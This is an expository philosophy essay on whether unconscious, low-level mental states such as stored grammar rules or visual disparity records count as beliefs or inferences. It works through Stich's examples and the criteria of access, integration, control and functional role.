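# Can low-level, unconscious states be beliefs or inferences? The criteria and how to apply them

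## The question, three examples and the basic concepts

A belief is a state of taking something to be so, such as that the shop is shut or that seven is a prime number. An inference is a step from things a person already believes to something further. Psychologists and neuroscientists use both words more widely. They credit speakers with knowledge of grammatical rules that no ordinary speaker can recite, and they describe the visual system as inferring how far away a surface is. These low-level states have content, meaning that they represent something as being so, but their owner cannot control them, or cannot combine them freely with what she believes, or cannot report them or bring them to mind when asked. Philosophers disagree about which of these limits matters, and about whether any such state or process is literally a belief or an inference or the scientists' words are just a convenient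 way of speaking.

Much of the debate goes back to the philosopher Stephen Stich's *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* (1978), which begins from an old problem about justification. People infer many of their beliefs from other beliefs, but they cannot infer all of them that way without going round in a circle or back for ever, so some beliefs must be non-inferential. Something in the mind still has to produce those beliefs. Stich coined the word "subdoxastic" for psychological states that help to cause beliefs without being beliefs themselves. His three examples are good tests because any criterion for belief or inference should classify each of them.

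### Stich's three examples

Take a speaker who has never studied grammar. A researcher shows her a few well-formed sentences and a few malformed ones, and she goes on to sort new sentences with impressive consistency. She says of a fresh sentence, and presumably believes, that it is grammatical. If the researcher asks how she reached that verdict, she has nothing to offer. Stich supposes that the mechanism behind her verdict draws on states that store information about the grammar of her language. One could picture it as a stock of rules plus a procedure that tries to derive the sentence from them. (Stich thought this particular picture wildly implausible as psychology, but it shows what using a stored rule might amount to.)

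The second example comes from Béla Julesz's experiments on stereoscopic vision, the perception of depth from small differences between the two eyes' views. Julesz filled a grid of 100 by 100 cells with black and white dots at random, so the pattern carried no information about depth. When both eyes received identical copies, viewers saw a flat field. When he shifted one region of one copy sideways, viewers saw that region in front of the rest if he had moved it toward the nose, and behind the rest if he had moved it toward the ear. They could not say why. Somewhere between the retina and the belief about depth, a mechanism has to measure the difference between the two images. Stich imagines one of its states representing that a certain dot lies five seconds of arc further toward the nose on the left retina than its counterpart on the right, but hardly anyone would say that the viewer believes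 this.

In the third example, as Stich tells it, the psychologist Eckhard Hess showed men two almost identical photographs of a young woman, one retouched to enlarge her pupils. The men regularly judged her more attractive in the retouched photograph, but they could not say why and generally could not point to any difference between the two. Stich infers that the men had a state that recorded pupil size and helped produce their judgment.

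That finding is poorly supported. *Emotional expressions beyond facial muscle actions*, an article on bodily signals in social perception, describes the 1965 design a little differently. It says that Hess enlarged the pupils in one picture, shrank them in the other, and measured the men's own pupils, which widened more at the picture with the large ones. It also says that the men called that woman prettier and softer. But *Beauty is in the iris* (Cossu, Trupia and Estes, 2024) reports that the 1965 paper contains no measure of attractiveness, and that the study Hess described in 1975 was unpublished and came without a sample size or statistics. The later results it surveys are mixed. Some experiments favoured large pupils and others small ones, often only for one sex of viewer or face. Five found no effect, each with at most 33 participants.

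Cossu and colleagues then ran six experiments, with hypotheses and analyses registered in advance. Bayes Business School's *Beauty is in the iris*, a summary from one author's university, puts the total at nearly 3,000 participants. Participants found faces more attractive with small pupils, but the effect was modest. In a pilot with 99 people, participants chose the small-pupil version 60 percent of the time. Liao, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *How Does Pupillary Response Contribute to Interpersonal Preference Evaluation?*, had found an effect in the same direction with line drawings, whereas *Small Pupils Lead to Lower Judgements of a Person's Characteristics* reports large differences in ratings for exaggerated pupils and no systematic effect on attractiveness for realistic ones. De Winter, Petermeijer and colleagues (2021), in *Replicating five pupillometry studies of Eckhard Hess*,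 repeated five of Hess's other studies, also with mixed results. They confirmed that pupils widen with mental effort and at arousing words, but did not find the sex differences Hess had reported or evidence that viewers' pupils mimic the pupils they look at.

The example serves its philosophical purpose whichever direction the effect runs, as long as some difference in the eyes shifts the viewer's judgment without the viewer noticing the difference. A more serious worry is that the state behind the judgment may record brightness rather than pupil size. Cossu and colleagues traced the effect to brightness, since a small pupil exposes more of the iris and makes the eye look brighter. It seems safest to treat the case as hypothetical and ask whether a state that did record pupil size and sway the judgment in this way would be a belief.

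### Belief, content, inference and consciousness

At any given moment, people are unaware of most of their beliefs. A woman busy with something else still has a belief about her mother's maiden name and can recall it if asked. Philosophers call the stored belief standing and the belief she is presently aware of occurrent. Some standing beliefs may never have been occurrent. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of the belief that oranges are not green, which we might attribute to someone who has never considered the matter. A few philosophers hold that all mental states are conscious, so that standing beliefs are not mental states, but this is an extreme minority position, as Dänzer notes in *The Personal/Subpersonal Distinction Revisited* (2023). On the usual view, then, we have no reason to deny that a state is a belief just because the person is not presently aware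 of it.

The content of a belief is what it represents to be so. A belief's functional role is its typical causes and effects, including its effects on other mental states. The belief that it is raining typically comes from seeing or hearing rain, or from someone's report, and together with a wish to stay dry it leads people to look for an umbrella. Stich explains content partly through role. On his account, a state represents that *p* if it resembles the belief that *p* in some interesting way, whether in its ordinary causes, the inferences it enters into, or its other effects. He sets no minimum degree of resemblance; how much is required depends on the needs of the research project. A state can therefore easily qualify as having content, and granting that something in the visual system represents disparity does not settle whether it is a belief.

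In a plain case of inference, a person believes that *p*, comes to believe that if *p* then *q*, and so comes to believe that *q*. Must every inference run from beliefs to beliefs? In *Thought* (1973), Gilbert Harman argued that perceivers use the stimulation of their senses in the way one uses beliefs in inference, which gives some reason to say that they believe it. Stich agreed that inference may well include such low-level states, but he gave up the principle that only beliefs can take part in inference, so he could still classify the states as subdoxastic. A process may therefore count as inference even if the states it connects are not beliefs, so the claim that a process is inference and the claim that its states are beliefs need separate defences.

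"Conscious" has two relevant senses. A content is access conscious when it is available to its owner for reasoning, report and the control of action. A state is phenomenally conscious when there is something it is like to be in it, as there is something it is like to taste salt. For Julesz's viewers, the apparent depth of the dots was conscious in both senses, but the disparity was conscious in neither. A theorist who says that beliefs must be able to become conscious might mean either sense, and the two requirements may exclude different states.

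### Personal and subpersonal descriptions

One quick way to deal with all three examples is to call the states subpersonal and leave it at that. The word comes from Daniel Dennett's *Content and Consciousness* (1969). We describe a whole person when we say that a woman recognises a famous painting, but only a part of her when we say that her fusiform gyrus (a brain region) recognises faces or that her early visual system judges depth from disparity. Dennett distinguished a level of explanation that deals with people, their sensations and their activities from "the sub-personal level of brains and events in the nervous system".

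Psychologists in the 1960s had begun to explain capacities such as depth perception by splitting them into simpler capacities and assigning each to a subsystem. Critics objected that this applied words to the parts that fit only the whole, like calling the hydrogen in water wet, and that it explained an intelligent agent by positing another one inside it. The standard reply to the second objection is that each subsystem is less clever than the system it helps to explain, until the analysis reaches parts simple enough to describe without psychological words. *The uses and abuses of the personal/subpersonal distinction* (Drayson, 2012) credits the psychologist Fred Attneave with that insight and presents Dennett's personal/subpersonal distinction as part of the same defence. Dänzer corrects this history by pointing out that in 1969 Dennett still rejected talk of subsystems that believe and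 infer, and allowed only that events in the nervous system have content. According to Dänzer, Dennett had changed his mind by 1978.

On the main point the two agree. Dennett was distinguishing ways of describing and explaining, and nothing in that distinction alone sorts states into two kinds. Dänzer compares two sentences:

- Paul believes that snow is white.
- Some internal state of Paul has the content that snow is white and plays the role of a belief.

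The first is a personal-level statement and the second a subpersonal one. Yet some functionalists, who take belief to consist in a state's playing the right functional role, hold that both sentences are about the same thing. If they are right, one state can be described at both levels. Dänzer therefore defines the levels by what a statement is *transparently* about, meaning the subject matter that is obvious to anyone who fully understands it. Personal-level statements are transparently about a person's mental events or intentional actions, and subpersonal ones are transparently about the person's parts or internal organisation. By this definition "Paul has a tear in his right calf muscle" is a subpersonal statement. Dänzer accepts this result for the sake of clarity, but it shows that we learn little about belief from the word "subpersonal".

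Drayson adds that neither kind of explanation has to posit inner states. Believing something may consist in standing in a relation to a proposition, without any particular item in the head that corresponds to the belief. Subpersonal theories may only be tools for locating the relevant part of the brain. Moving from two kinds of explanation to two kinds of state therefore requires a further claim about what exists. One popular claim of this sort, that beliefs are functional or computational states, makes every belief a state that some subpersonal theory posits.

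Stich drew a different distinction, between beliefs and subdoxastic states, which both appear in the kind of theory he had in mind but differ in access and inferential integration. Philosophers have since come to call his subdoxastic states "subpersonal", so "subpersonal state" can now mean any state that a subpersonal theory posits, or only one that matches nothing in everyday psychology. Drayson's survey *The personal/subpersonal distinction* points out that José Bermúdez shifts from the first sense to the second. He describes Jerry Fodor's computational theory of thought as a theory of subpersonal architecture, which is true in the wide sense. He then says that subpersonal states cannot interact freely with conscious reasoning, which is true in the narrow sense. His conclusion that Fodor's theory cannot account for how people evaluate their own thinking therefore does not follow.

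All of this assumes what Dänzer calls a thin reading of the distinction, which doesn't depend on any contested theory of mind. John McDowell and Jennifer Hornsby give it a thick reading. For them, personal-level explanation makes people intelligible by showing that they think and act roughly as reason requires, and no account of mechanisms could replace or reduce it. Words such as "belief" belong only in explanations of this kind. If they are right, a state that figures only in subpersonal explanation is not a belief. But that result depends on their theory of belief, so calling a state "subpersonal" gives someone who doubts the theory no reason to deny that it is a belief. Neither side can simply appeal to Dennett. *Personal and Subpersonal Explanation*, an abstract for a 2026 conference, argues that his 1969 book supports both readings, because he thought that we leave the subject of pain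 behind when we turn to the nervous system, but also held that a person's real reason for acting has a counterpart with the same content among the events that cause the action.

A more radical response is to reject the division into levels. Rupert, in *Naturalism Meets the Personal Level*, denies that persons and their special properties occupy a distinct layer of reality, or that a separate vocabulary for such a layer is useful in explanation. He argues that the best models of intelligent behaviour mix supposedly personal states with supposedly subpersonal ones, and that sorting these states into levels adds nothing to the models. McDowell could reply that rational explanation does not compete with causal modelling, and Rupert grants that a thoroughgoing anti-naturalist may be unmoved by his argument. Rupert's view still allows for beliefs, desires and conscious states as components of the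 mixed models. If he is right, only someone who holds that beliefs must belong to a distinct personal level would have to conclude that nobody believes anything.

One could still ask whether a state belongs to the person, but the grammatical subject of a sentence doesn't settle this. Rupert points out that even a sentence about someone's cognitive system can have the person as its subject, as in "John is such that his cognitive system encodes and applies an axiomatic grammar". Conscious awareness is a poor guide as well. English speakers reliably say "cute old purple house" and never "purple old cute house" without knowing that they follow an order, and the *Encyclopedia* entry would still attribute that capacity to the speaker. The entry considers integration with the person's behaviour instead, but leaves open how much integration is needed and whether reflexes count. The argument is then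 about what a belief must be like, and no longer uses the word "subpersonal".

To find out whether a stored rule or a record of disparity is a belief, we have to test for belief directly. It helps to establish first in what way the state is low-level, because poor control, poor integration and lack of access are different limits, and one may occur without the others. We can then apply four tests. The functional test is whether the state does what beliefs do, and the normative test is whether standards of rationality apply to it. The phenomenal test concerns whether a belief must be able to reach consciousness, and the content test concerns what the state represents and whether whoever has the state can think that content. Inference has further conditions, which concern the step from one state to the next. We can then apply all these criteria to the disputed cases of perception, implicit attitudes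 (evaluations that psychologists infer from fast or indirect responses) and the internal states of artificial neural networks.

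## How to tell whether a state is low-level: control, integration and access

A stored rule of grammar is more limited than an ordinary belief in control, integration and access, so we can't tell from it which of these limits matters. To find out, we need a separate test for each limit and some cases in which the tests give different results.

### Access

According to Stich's test for access, if a woman believes that *p* and someone asks her whether *p* is the case, she will generally say that it is, provided that she is psychologically and physiologically normal, cooperative and attentive, understands the question and has no motive to deceive. The question is about *p*, not about her own mind. A toddler who believes that the dog is outside can agree that it is, but often can't answer "Do you believe that?" If the test required people to describe their beliefs as beliefs, many toddlers would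 therefore count as having none.

Reporting is also only a sign of access. Someone who is temporarily paralysed or prefers to keep quiet says nothing when asked, but the question still brings the content to her mind.

Psychoanalysis poses a problem for the conditional because it describes beliefs that people can't report even when attentive and willing. Stich has qualms about psychoanalytic theory, but he doesn't want his criterion to rule it out. He therefore amends the conditional to include repressed beliefs, requiring only that the person would report the belief if no psychological mechanism were blocking the ordinary route from belief to report or awareness.

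The clause is easy to abuse, because it would count every inaccessible state as accessible if a failure to report were enough evidence that access was blocked. Anyone who appeals to a block therefore needs other evidence for it. Stich concedes that some unsuspected mechanism might be blocking our access to the visual system's records of disparity, in which case those records would resemble repressed beliefs. He thinks evidence of such a block might persuade us to call them beliefs, but we would be much more reluctant to accept beliefs that are by nature closed to consciousness.

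The test can also wrongly classify a low-level state as a belief. In the pupil example, some of the men might have noticed the difference between the photographs if asked about pupil size. That looks like access, since a question can also bring an ordinary standing belief to mind. Stich suggests that a woman asked for her mother's maiden name retrieves a belief she already had, whereas a question about the pupils makes the viewer form a new belief, perhaps with the help of the state that had already recorded their size. A correct answer therefore doesn't show that the earlier state was a belief.

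Taking the photographs away before asking would help a little in telling retrieval from formation, because a viewer who then answers correctly hasn't simply looked again, although he may be working the answer out from a remembered image. Stich offers no such check. He admits that we are less reluctant to call the state a belief here than in his other two examples, and he attributes the remaining reluctance to the state's poor integration. So even on his account, access doesn't settle the pupil example.

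Access also depends on how the question is worded. Marley-Payne, in *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, borrows an example about spelling. Many people can't think of a four-letter English word that ends in E-N-Y, even though they can spell "deny" immediately. They have the information in both cases but access it only when asked to spell the word.

Whether a state counts as accessible also depends on what form of answer we accept. Marley-Payne describes Maya, who finds her way around Brussels by consulting a mental image of the city. The image is conscious and she relies on it knowingly, but she couldn't put most of what it shows into words. Drayson, in *The fragmented mind*, discusses a pianist who can't describe how she plays "Moon River". The philosopher Jason Stanley's proposal suggests that she might still be able to assert what she knows by saying "this is the way to play it".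 If pointing to one's own performance counts as a report, access to the content of skills becomes much easier to establish. It seems best to count Maya's map as accessible because she can bring it to mind, and to note separately that she can't verbalise it. For the pianist, we would need to know whether she is aware of the instructions that guide her fingers or only of the resulting playing.

### Integration

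Stich calls beliefs "inferentially promiscuous", meaning that almost any belief can help lead to almost any other, given suitable further beliefs. He doesn't claim that people draw every conclusion that follows from their beliefs, or that they reason validly.

His best-known illustration involves the linguist Noam Chomsky. Let *r* be a rule of grammar that your language-processing mechanism stores, and suppose that you have come to believe that if *r*, then Chomsky is seriously mistaken. The stored rule and the conditional belief together would entail that Chomsky is seriously mistaken, but you don't draw that conclusion. Now suppose instead that you believe *r*, perhaps after reading a paper on syntax. You are likely to conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, and you would do so even if *r* were false and your language mechanism stored some other rule. (The philosopher Declan Smithies has since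 used the same example to make a point about rationality.)

Both states in the comparison represent *r*, so a difference in what they represent can't explain why only one leads to the conclusion. Stich allows that the stored rule helps to produce beliefs about which sentences are grammatical and what other people have said. He claims only that the rule can affect other beliefs in far fewer ways than a belief in *r* could.

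A full test of integration covers what can produce or revise a state as well as what the state can produce. A person could come to believe that a dot is displaced on her left retina because a trustworthy researcher told her so, or because she read it off an instrument. Any belief could lead her to that conclusion if she also believed a suitable conditional. Her visual system's record of the same displacement depends on what reaches her two retinas, and Stich thinks that most likely no beliefs can lead to it by inference.

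Jerry Fodor's notion of informational encapsulation applies to mental systems rather than to single states. A system is encapsulated to the extent that it can't use information stored elsewhere in the mind. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), Fodor calls this perhaps the most important aspect of a module, a specialised mental system of the kind he thought responsible for perception and language, and he stresses that modularity comes in degrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* contrasts encapsulation, which restricts the information flowing into a system, with inaccessibility, which restricts the rest of the mind's access to the system's workings.

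The Müller-Lyer illusion shows that a state's integration can differ between the input side and the output side. Two lines of equal length appear unequal because one has arrowheads at its ends and the other has tails. A viewer who measures the lines and knows that they are equal still sees one as longer, so her knowledge evidently doesn't reach the process that fixes how they look. But she can easily report the result of that process and reason from it to many conclusions, for instance that she is looking at an illusion. The apparent length would therefore count as isolated if we tested only the input side, and as well integrated if we tested only the output side.

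Encapsulation doesn't rule out a process being an inference, either. In his *Précis of The Modularity of Mind* (1985), Fodor accepts that perceptual processes are inferential but doubts that they are sensitive to whatever the perceiver believes or wants. He complains that earlier theorists conflated these two claims.

Marley-Payne distinguishes a strong requirement, that a belief be integrated with all the person's other beliefs, from a weak one, that it be integrated with enough of them. Ordinary beliefs fail the strong requirement. Someone who can spell "many", "deny", "tiny", "pony" and "puny" has the information that every vowel occurs before N-Y in some English word, but she may be unable to put it together when asked. Drayson describes a similar case from David Lewis, who believed that Nassau Street ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that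 the two were roughly parallel. He could have reported each belief on request, but they guided him in different situations and he had not brought them together.

A defender of the strong requirement could reply that these are lapses of performance, and that the mind isn't designed to keep the beliefs apart. Marley-Payne answers that this depends on an unsettled empirical question. If the mind consists largely of modules, as Peter Carruthers argues, even the states people can report may be cut off from one another by design, and the strong requirement would then imply that nobody has beliefs.

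According to Marley-Payne, the weak requirement lets in many states that people can't report. One example is a rally from the 2006 Wimbledon final, in which Roger Federer drew Rafael Nadal to one side of the court with three backhands and then wrong-footed him with two hard shots the other way. Federer seems to have combined what he knew of Nadal's speed, his own abilities and the flight of the ball, too fast for conscious deliberation. The breadth of the input is impressive, but the Chomsky example tests the output, and the rally provides little evidence about that. We would need to know whether the state that registered Nadal's position could also have led Federer to a conclusion unrelated to the next shot.

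Marley-Payne's example of Ben, adapted from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, is better evidence of integration on the output side. Ben has heard that roadworks will close the bridge he usually takes to work, and he says so to anyone who asks. Yet he sets off on the old route, and he takes his dry cleaning along because the cleaner's is on the way. If he fancies a bagel, he adjusts his course to pass the deli. Whatever state leads Ben to act as if the bridge were open seems to combine with his other beliefs and desires. But the description of the case also allows a sceptical reading, on which Ben drives that way out of habit, fails to recall the closure, and plans his errands around the habit using ordinary beliefs about shops.

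In a commentary on Marley-Payne's paper, Keith Frankish proposes that people have two partly separate inferential systems, one for beliefs that work through conscious thought and another for beliefs that work without it. A belief would then need to be integrated only with others in its own system. Marley-Payne replies that beliefs divide into more than two clusters and prefers to say that a person believes something relative to a task. Both proposals make it easier for an unreportable state to count as integrated, but they also weaken the test, because a subsystem with only one task could satisfy it by being well connected internally. Stich's procedure, which compares the state with an ordinary belief of the same content, still works because it measures how far the state's connections reach and doesn't need a fixed threshold.

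### Control

People don't choose how their visual systems process disparity, but this lack of control isn't enough to make the processing low-level. People don't choose their beliefs either, at least in the way they choose to raise a hand. Nobody can come to believe that it is Christmas Day just because she would like it to be. If a state were low-level whenever its owner couldn't adopt it by deciding to, nearly every belief would be low-level.

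Hieronymi (2004), in *Controlling Attitudes*, argues that believing at will is impossible in principle. Her argument depends on the difference between reasons that show a belief would be good to have and reasons that bear on whether it is true. Suppose your life depends on giving convincing testimony that the butler is innocent, and you are a terrible liar. You then have an excellent reason to want to believe that he is innocent. But to believe it, you have to settle whether he is innocent, and the danger to your life has no bearing on that. You could still produce the belief in yourself, for example by taking a pill if a suitable one existed, but you would then be manipulating your own mind.

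Managerial control, as Hieronymi calls it, is the sort people have over cars and coffee cups. People often use it on their beliefs too. Someone who can't sleep for worrying whether her friends got home through a storm may phone them, hoping to come to believe that they are safe. Her wish to sleep is a reason to make the call, but only what she learns from the call is a reason to believe that they are home. Someone who believes that the drive to the airport will take forty-five minutes exercises what Hieronymi calls *evaluative control* when she learns that she has to leave at rush hour and reconsiders. In settling on a new answer, she changes her belief, with no further step to take.

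Some philosophers think belief can be intentional. Steup (2017), in *Believing intentionally*, describes people who have reasons on both sides of a question, deliberate, and then adopt an attitude because they have decided to. Kearl, in *Epistemic control without voluntarism*, models control over belief on control over action, but acknowledges that many philosophers deny there is any such distinctive control. If Steup is right, people can decide to hold some beliefs. But the examples involve people with reasons on both sides, and they don't suggest that someone standing in the rain could decide to believe it is dry. Whether a person can choose a state would therefore still be a poor general test of whether it is a belief.

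Managerial control doesn't distinguish beliefs from low-level states, because people have it over both. A person viewing one of Julesz's stereograms, for example, can stop her visual system from measuring disparity by shutting one eye. We therefore test for evaluative control, by giving the person reason to change her mind about the state's content and seeing whether the state changes accordingly. The belief about the drive passes this test, but the apparent difference between the Müller-Lyer lines doesn't, because it persists after she changes her mind about their length.

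This test can mislead when people are slow or selective in revising their beliefs. Marley-Payne imagines a student of set theory who reads sound proofs that there are different sizes of infinity but needs several attempts before he believes it. In another example, a teenager ignores his family's advice about the job market but would accept the same advice from friends. Neither case shows a lack of evaluative control, because neither person has yet changed his mind, and the test applies only once he has reached a verdict. It then overlaps with the input side of integration, because it is a test of whether one input, the person's own answer to whether *p*, can revise the state. We should therefore be wary of counting poor control and poor integration as independent evidence.

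So far "control" has meant control over a state. Paul Boghossian, in his account of inference, considers whether a process, reasoning, must be voluntary. Aaron Zimmerman, in *Belief: A Pragmatic Picture* (2018), connects belief with control over action. On his view, people use their beliefs to guide what they do by focusing attention and exercising control, and the more automatic an action is, the less belief contributes to it. Someone who has just moved house may give her old address when asked where she lives. Zimmerman holds that she doesn't believe her answer, which comes from "relatively automatic linguistic habits". If she had attended to the question, she would have given her new address, which is what she believes.

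Mandelbaum (2019), in *Assimilation and control*, objects that attention can vary while beliefs stay the same. A basketball player attends far more closely to a free throw that will decide a game than to one she takes for fun, but she has the same beliefs about the ball and the basket each time. If she believes that she should bend her knees, she still believes it when she is fooling around. Zimmerman could answer that information counts as belief if the person *would* use it when attentive, even if she isn't attentive now. This would deal with the free throws, but distracted actions could then draw on beliefs too, so Zimmerman would have to give up much of the proposed link between automatic action and the absence of belief.

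Mandelbaum's main evidence that distracted actions do draw on beliefs comes from a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but many people say ten, especially when they have to memorise a pattern of dots and answer at once. Even to reach the wrong answer, they have to use the prices in the question, which they learned a moment earlier, so the answer can't be an ingrained habit like the old address. Mandelbaum also cites results from Bago and De Neys in which about 90 percent of people gave the same answer with and without the extra load, although only about 14 percent of first answers were correct. He takes this to suggest that the same states are involved in both conditions. The stability is weaker evidence than the use of new information, since people may stick with an answer once they have given it.

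Another argument relies on an experiment on smokers by Gu and colleagues. Activity in the ventral striatum, a brain region involved in learning from reward, was high when the smokers believed that their cigarettes contained nicotine and low when they didn't, whatever the cigarettes contained. This shows that a belief can affect a process over which people have very little control. But the belief was an ordinary one that any of the smokers could have reported, so the experiment doesn't show that a state inside the low-level process is a belief.

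Mandelbaum adds that people seldom act with full attention and self-control, so on Zimmerman's view belief would play a surprisingly small part in daily life. Together, the objections make a good case against concluding that no belief produced an action just because it was automatic. They don't show that every state behind an automatic action is a belief, since reflexes are automatic too and don't come from beliefs. Control over the action is the wrong thing to measure for identifying low-level states.

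### Cases in which the criteria come apart

The table applies the three tests to the examples, with "control" meaning evaluative control. Some entries are judgments about imagined people. Bob, another of Marley-Payne's characters, is a baseball fielder who can't say where a ball will land but runs to the right place to catch it.

| State | Control | Integration | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored rule *r* | No | Narrow | No |
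| Record of pupil size | Probably not | Narrow | Unclear: asking may create a new belief |
| Apparent length of the Müller-Lyer lines | No | Narrow input, wide output | Yes |
| Lewis's beliefs about the street and the railway | Yes | Wide, but not with one another | Yes |
| Maya's mental map | Partial: sights of the city update it, statistics about the city don't | Partial | Conscious, but mostly not in words |
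| Bob's estimate of where the ball will land | Doubtful: it follows what he sees | Several sources, one known use | No |
| Ben's treating the bridge as open | Not at first; it fades after a few mistakes | Fairly wide, on Marley-Payne's reading | No: he says that it is closed |

The apparent length of the lines and Ben's state differ most sharply. Ben can't report that he treats the bridge as open, yet this state seems to guide a range of his plans. The viewer can report how the lines look, but can't change how they look by changing her mind. Calling both states "low-level" without saying more would hide the features that matter for deciding whether either is a belief. Implicit attitudes raise the same difficulty. The philosopher Neil Levy calls them "patchy endorsements" because they enter into only some of the inferences that beliefs do.

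### The risk of circularity

If a theorist defines low-level states as poorly integrated and beliefs as well integrated, then no low-level state is a belief, and no experiment could show otherwise. Definitions in terms of access or control have the same result. A theorist who defines belief as whatever guides action in a sophisticated way reaches the opposite answer just as easily, since many states that people can't report do that. Marley-Payne, who favours an account of this sort, warns against dismissing Federer's grasp of the rally as "mere practical knowledge", because whether practical knowledge involves belief is part of the dispute.

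Stich argues for his criteria by starting from intuitive verdicts about his three examples and looking for the features that explain them. This is a reasonable way to analyse the everyday concept of belief, but it persuades only those who share the verdicts. Marley-Payne thinks Stich is mistaken to find it obvious that people can report all their beliefs. Harman would extend the word "belief" to the states Stich excludes. Stich replies that if the old boundary marks a real psychological difference, psychologists would then need a new word for the states we now call beliefs. On this view, the important question is whether accessible, well-integrated states form a distinct kind, whatever we call them.

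Stich noticed that access and integration usually occur together. He suspected that this was no accident, but he had no mechanism to propose. If psychologists found one mechanism that explained both, they would have a reason, independent of any definition of belief, to treat the boundary between beliefs and low-level states as real. If cases like Ben's turned out to be common, the boundary would look more like a convenient way to classify states.

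For now, we can avoid the circle by describing a state's limits without calling it "low-level". We might say, for example, that Ben can't report the state, that it combines with his plans for errands, and that being told of the closure didn't remove it. Whether a state with those limits can be a belief is then a substantive question. Anyone who says it can't, because beliefs must be better integrated or open to report, needs a reason for that requirement that doesn't already assume which states are beliefs.

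## The functional test: does the state do what beliefs do?

Functionalists can explain why a belief should be integrated without assuming in advance which states are beliefs. They hold that a state is a belief because of its functional role. If that role involves combining with other beliefs, a state that can't combine with them isn't a belief, however accurately it represents the world. If a state that nobody can report plays the whole role, a functionalist has no obvious reason to deny that it's a belief.

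### The role of belief

*Belief* (Mandelbaum and Ballarini, 2025) divides the functional role of belief into input, internal and output conditions. Suppose a woman hears drops on the roof and comes to believe that it is raining. Her belief responds to evidence (input), so she will give it up if she looks out and sees a neighbour's sprinkler. It combines with other beliefs (internal), so if she believes that her washing is outside, she will conclude that it is getting wet. It also combines with desires to guide action (output). She wants dry clothes, so she goes out to fetch the washing. All else being equal, someone who wants something will take an action they believe will bring it about.

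Responding to evidence and yielding new beliefs overlap with evaluative control and integration, but the link with desire is a further requirement. An ordinary belief can serve any number of desires. The woman can use her belief about the rain to protect her washing, to get out of a walk or to win a bet on the weather. The philosopher Gareth Evans thought that a speaker's knowledge of the theory of meaning for her language was different. In a passage quoted in Thompson's *Believe It or Not* (2016), he writes that this information is "not even potentially at the service of any other project of the agent". Thompson concludes that such states are subdoxastic, even if they contribute to every sentence the speaker utters. A state can therefore influence action constantly and still fail this part of the test, which depends on the range of desires the state can serve.

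The evidence condition is the most disputed. Some religious and political beliefs, and some clinical delusions, hardly change in response to evidence, although they otherwise behave like beliefs. Mandelbaum and Ballarini describe three positions on these cases. Some philosophers conclude that beliefs don't have to respond to evidence, and others that these attitudes aren't beliefs. Critics of both views say the attitudes do respond to evidence but that something else, such as the need to protect one's self-image, masks the response.

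Anyone who defends low-level beliefs by saying that their response to evidence is masked too needs independent evidence of the mask, just as Stich needed independent evidence of a psychological block on access. If a partisan revises most of her beliefs readily and resists only when her self-image is at stake, we have some reason to suspect interference. We have no similar reason to think that the visual system's record of disparity would respond to testimony without interference.

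### An inner state or a pattern of dispositions?

Some functionalists base their description of belief's role on everyday generalisations about belief, while psychofunctionalists leave it to psychology to discover the role. *Against dispositionalism* (Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum 2017) defends a psychofunctional theory on which believing something is standing in a certain relation to a structured mental representation. The generalisations that govern how people acquire, store and change beliefs determine which relation it is.

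The representational part of this theory owes much to Jerry Fodor. The thought that tigers have stripes and the thought that tigers are orange share a component that represents tigers, which explains why both are about tigers. A person can also believe, deny or hope the same thing, and representationalists explain this by saying that she stands in different relations to the same representation. Fodor pictured these relations as a "belief box" and a "desire box" into which the mind can put representations of the same type. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum dislike this picture because it suggests that the mind keeps all its beliefs in one place, whereas the boxes were only meant to stand for the relations.

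On this theory, to show that a representation of disparity in the visual system is a belief, we would need evidence that it obeys the generalisations that hold for beliefs. Those generalisations may turn out to be surprising. Mandelbaum and Ballarini describe a "Spinozan" theory on which people automatically believe whatever proposition they encounter and can reject it only afterwards, with effort. If that theory is correct, a belief need not begin as a response to evidence, and psychofunctionalists would have to rewrite the evidence condition. The three-part role is therefore provisional. A low-level state that fails it might satisfy a later version, but that version would still have to fit ordinary beliefs.

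In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2000), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel defines belief by dispositions rather than by an inner state. On his account, to believe something is to match, closely enough and in the right respects, the cluster of dispositions we associate with believing it. Someone who believes there is beer in the fridge, for example, is disposed to say so, to go to the fridge when she wants a beer, to be surprised if she finds none, and to conclude that there is something in the fridge. These dispositions concern behaviour, conscious experience and reasoning. No single one is necessary or sufficient, and how close the match has to be depends on why we are asking. Some failures don't count against the belief. Joe may be too stingy to offer his guest a beer, or even to admit he has any, and still fully believe it is there.

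In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, Schwitzgebel compares believing with being an extravert. Being an extravert consists in having a certain pattern of dispositions. An extravert's brain makes her outgoing, but anyone with the same pattern would be just as extraverted, whatever her brain was like. He holds that neural states and low-level functional architecture are likewise no part of what makes someone a believer.

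On Schwitzgebel's account, a person can be in between believing something and not believing it. Geraldine, for example, sincerely denies that her teenage son smokes marijuana and criticises a friend whose daughter uses drugs. Yet she grows suspicious when he comes home late with bloodshot eyes, and in some moods she would tell her therapist that he smokes. She is quite confident of opposite things in different situations, rather than moderately confident that he smokes. Schwitzgebel thinks that once we have described all her dispositions, there is no further fact about what she really believes. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think there may well be such a fact, because Geraldine could have stored two contradictory beliefs separately and be using them on different occasions.

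Someone who believes that there are eight planets presumably agrees that there are fewer than 127, but it is unclear whether she believed that all along. In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* (2023), Schwitzgebel calls this the Problem of Tacit Belief and regards it as an embarrassment for representationalists. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply, as before, that an experiment could settle the question. Inferring something usually takes longer than activating a stored representation, so if she has stored only the number eight, she should take longer to judge the sentence about 127. They describe a stored representation here as "literally believed", but on their theory being stored isn't enough to make a rule of grammar a belief. The representation must also stand in the belief relation, and reaction times alone can't show that it does.

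The two theories raise different questions about low-level states. A representationalist can ask whether the rule in a speaker's language mechanism is a belief. On Schwitzgebel's account, the question is whether the speaker believes the rule, and the inner state at most helps explain her dispositions. His example of a driver suggests an answer. She may know when and how far to turn the wheel to get into her driveway without being able to say so. Schwitzgebel calls this "modularized believing" because she matches the pattern for a belief within a narrow practical domain and deviates from it almost everywhere else. A speaker seems to be in a similar position with the rules of her grammar, although she probably has even fewer of the dispositions that go with believing them.

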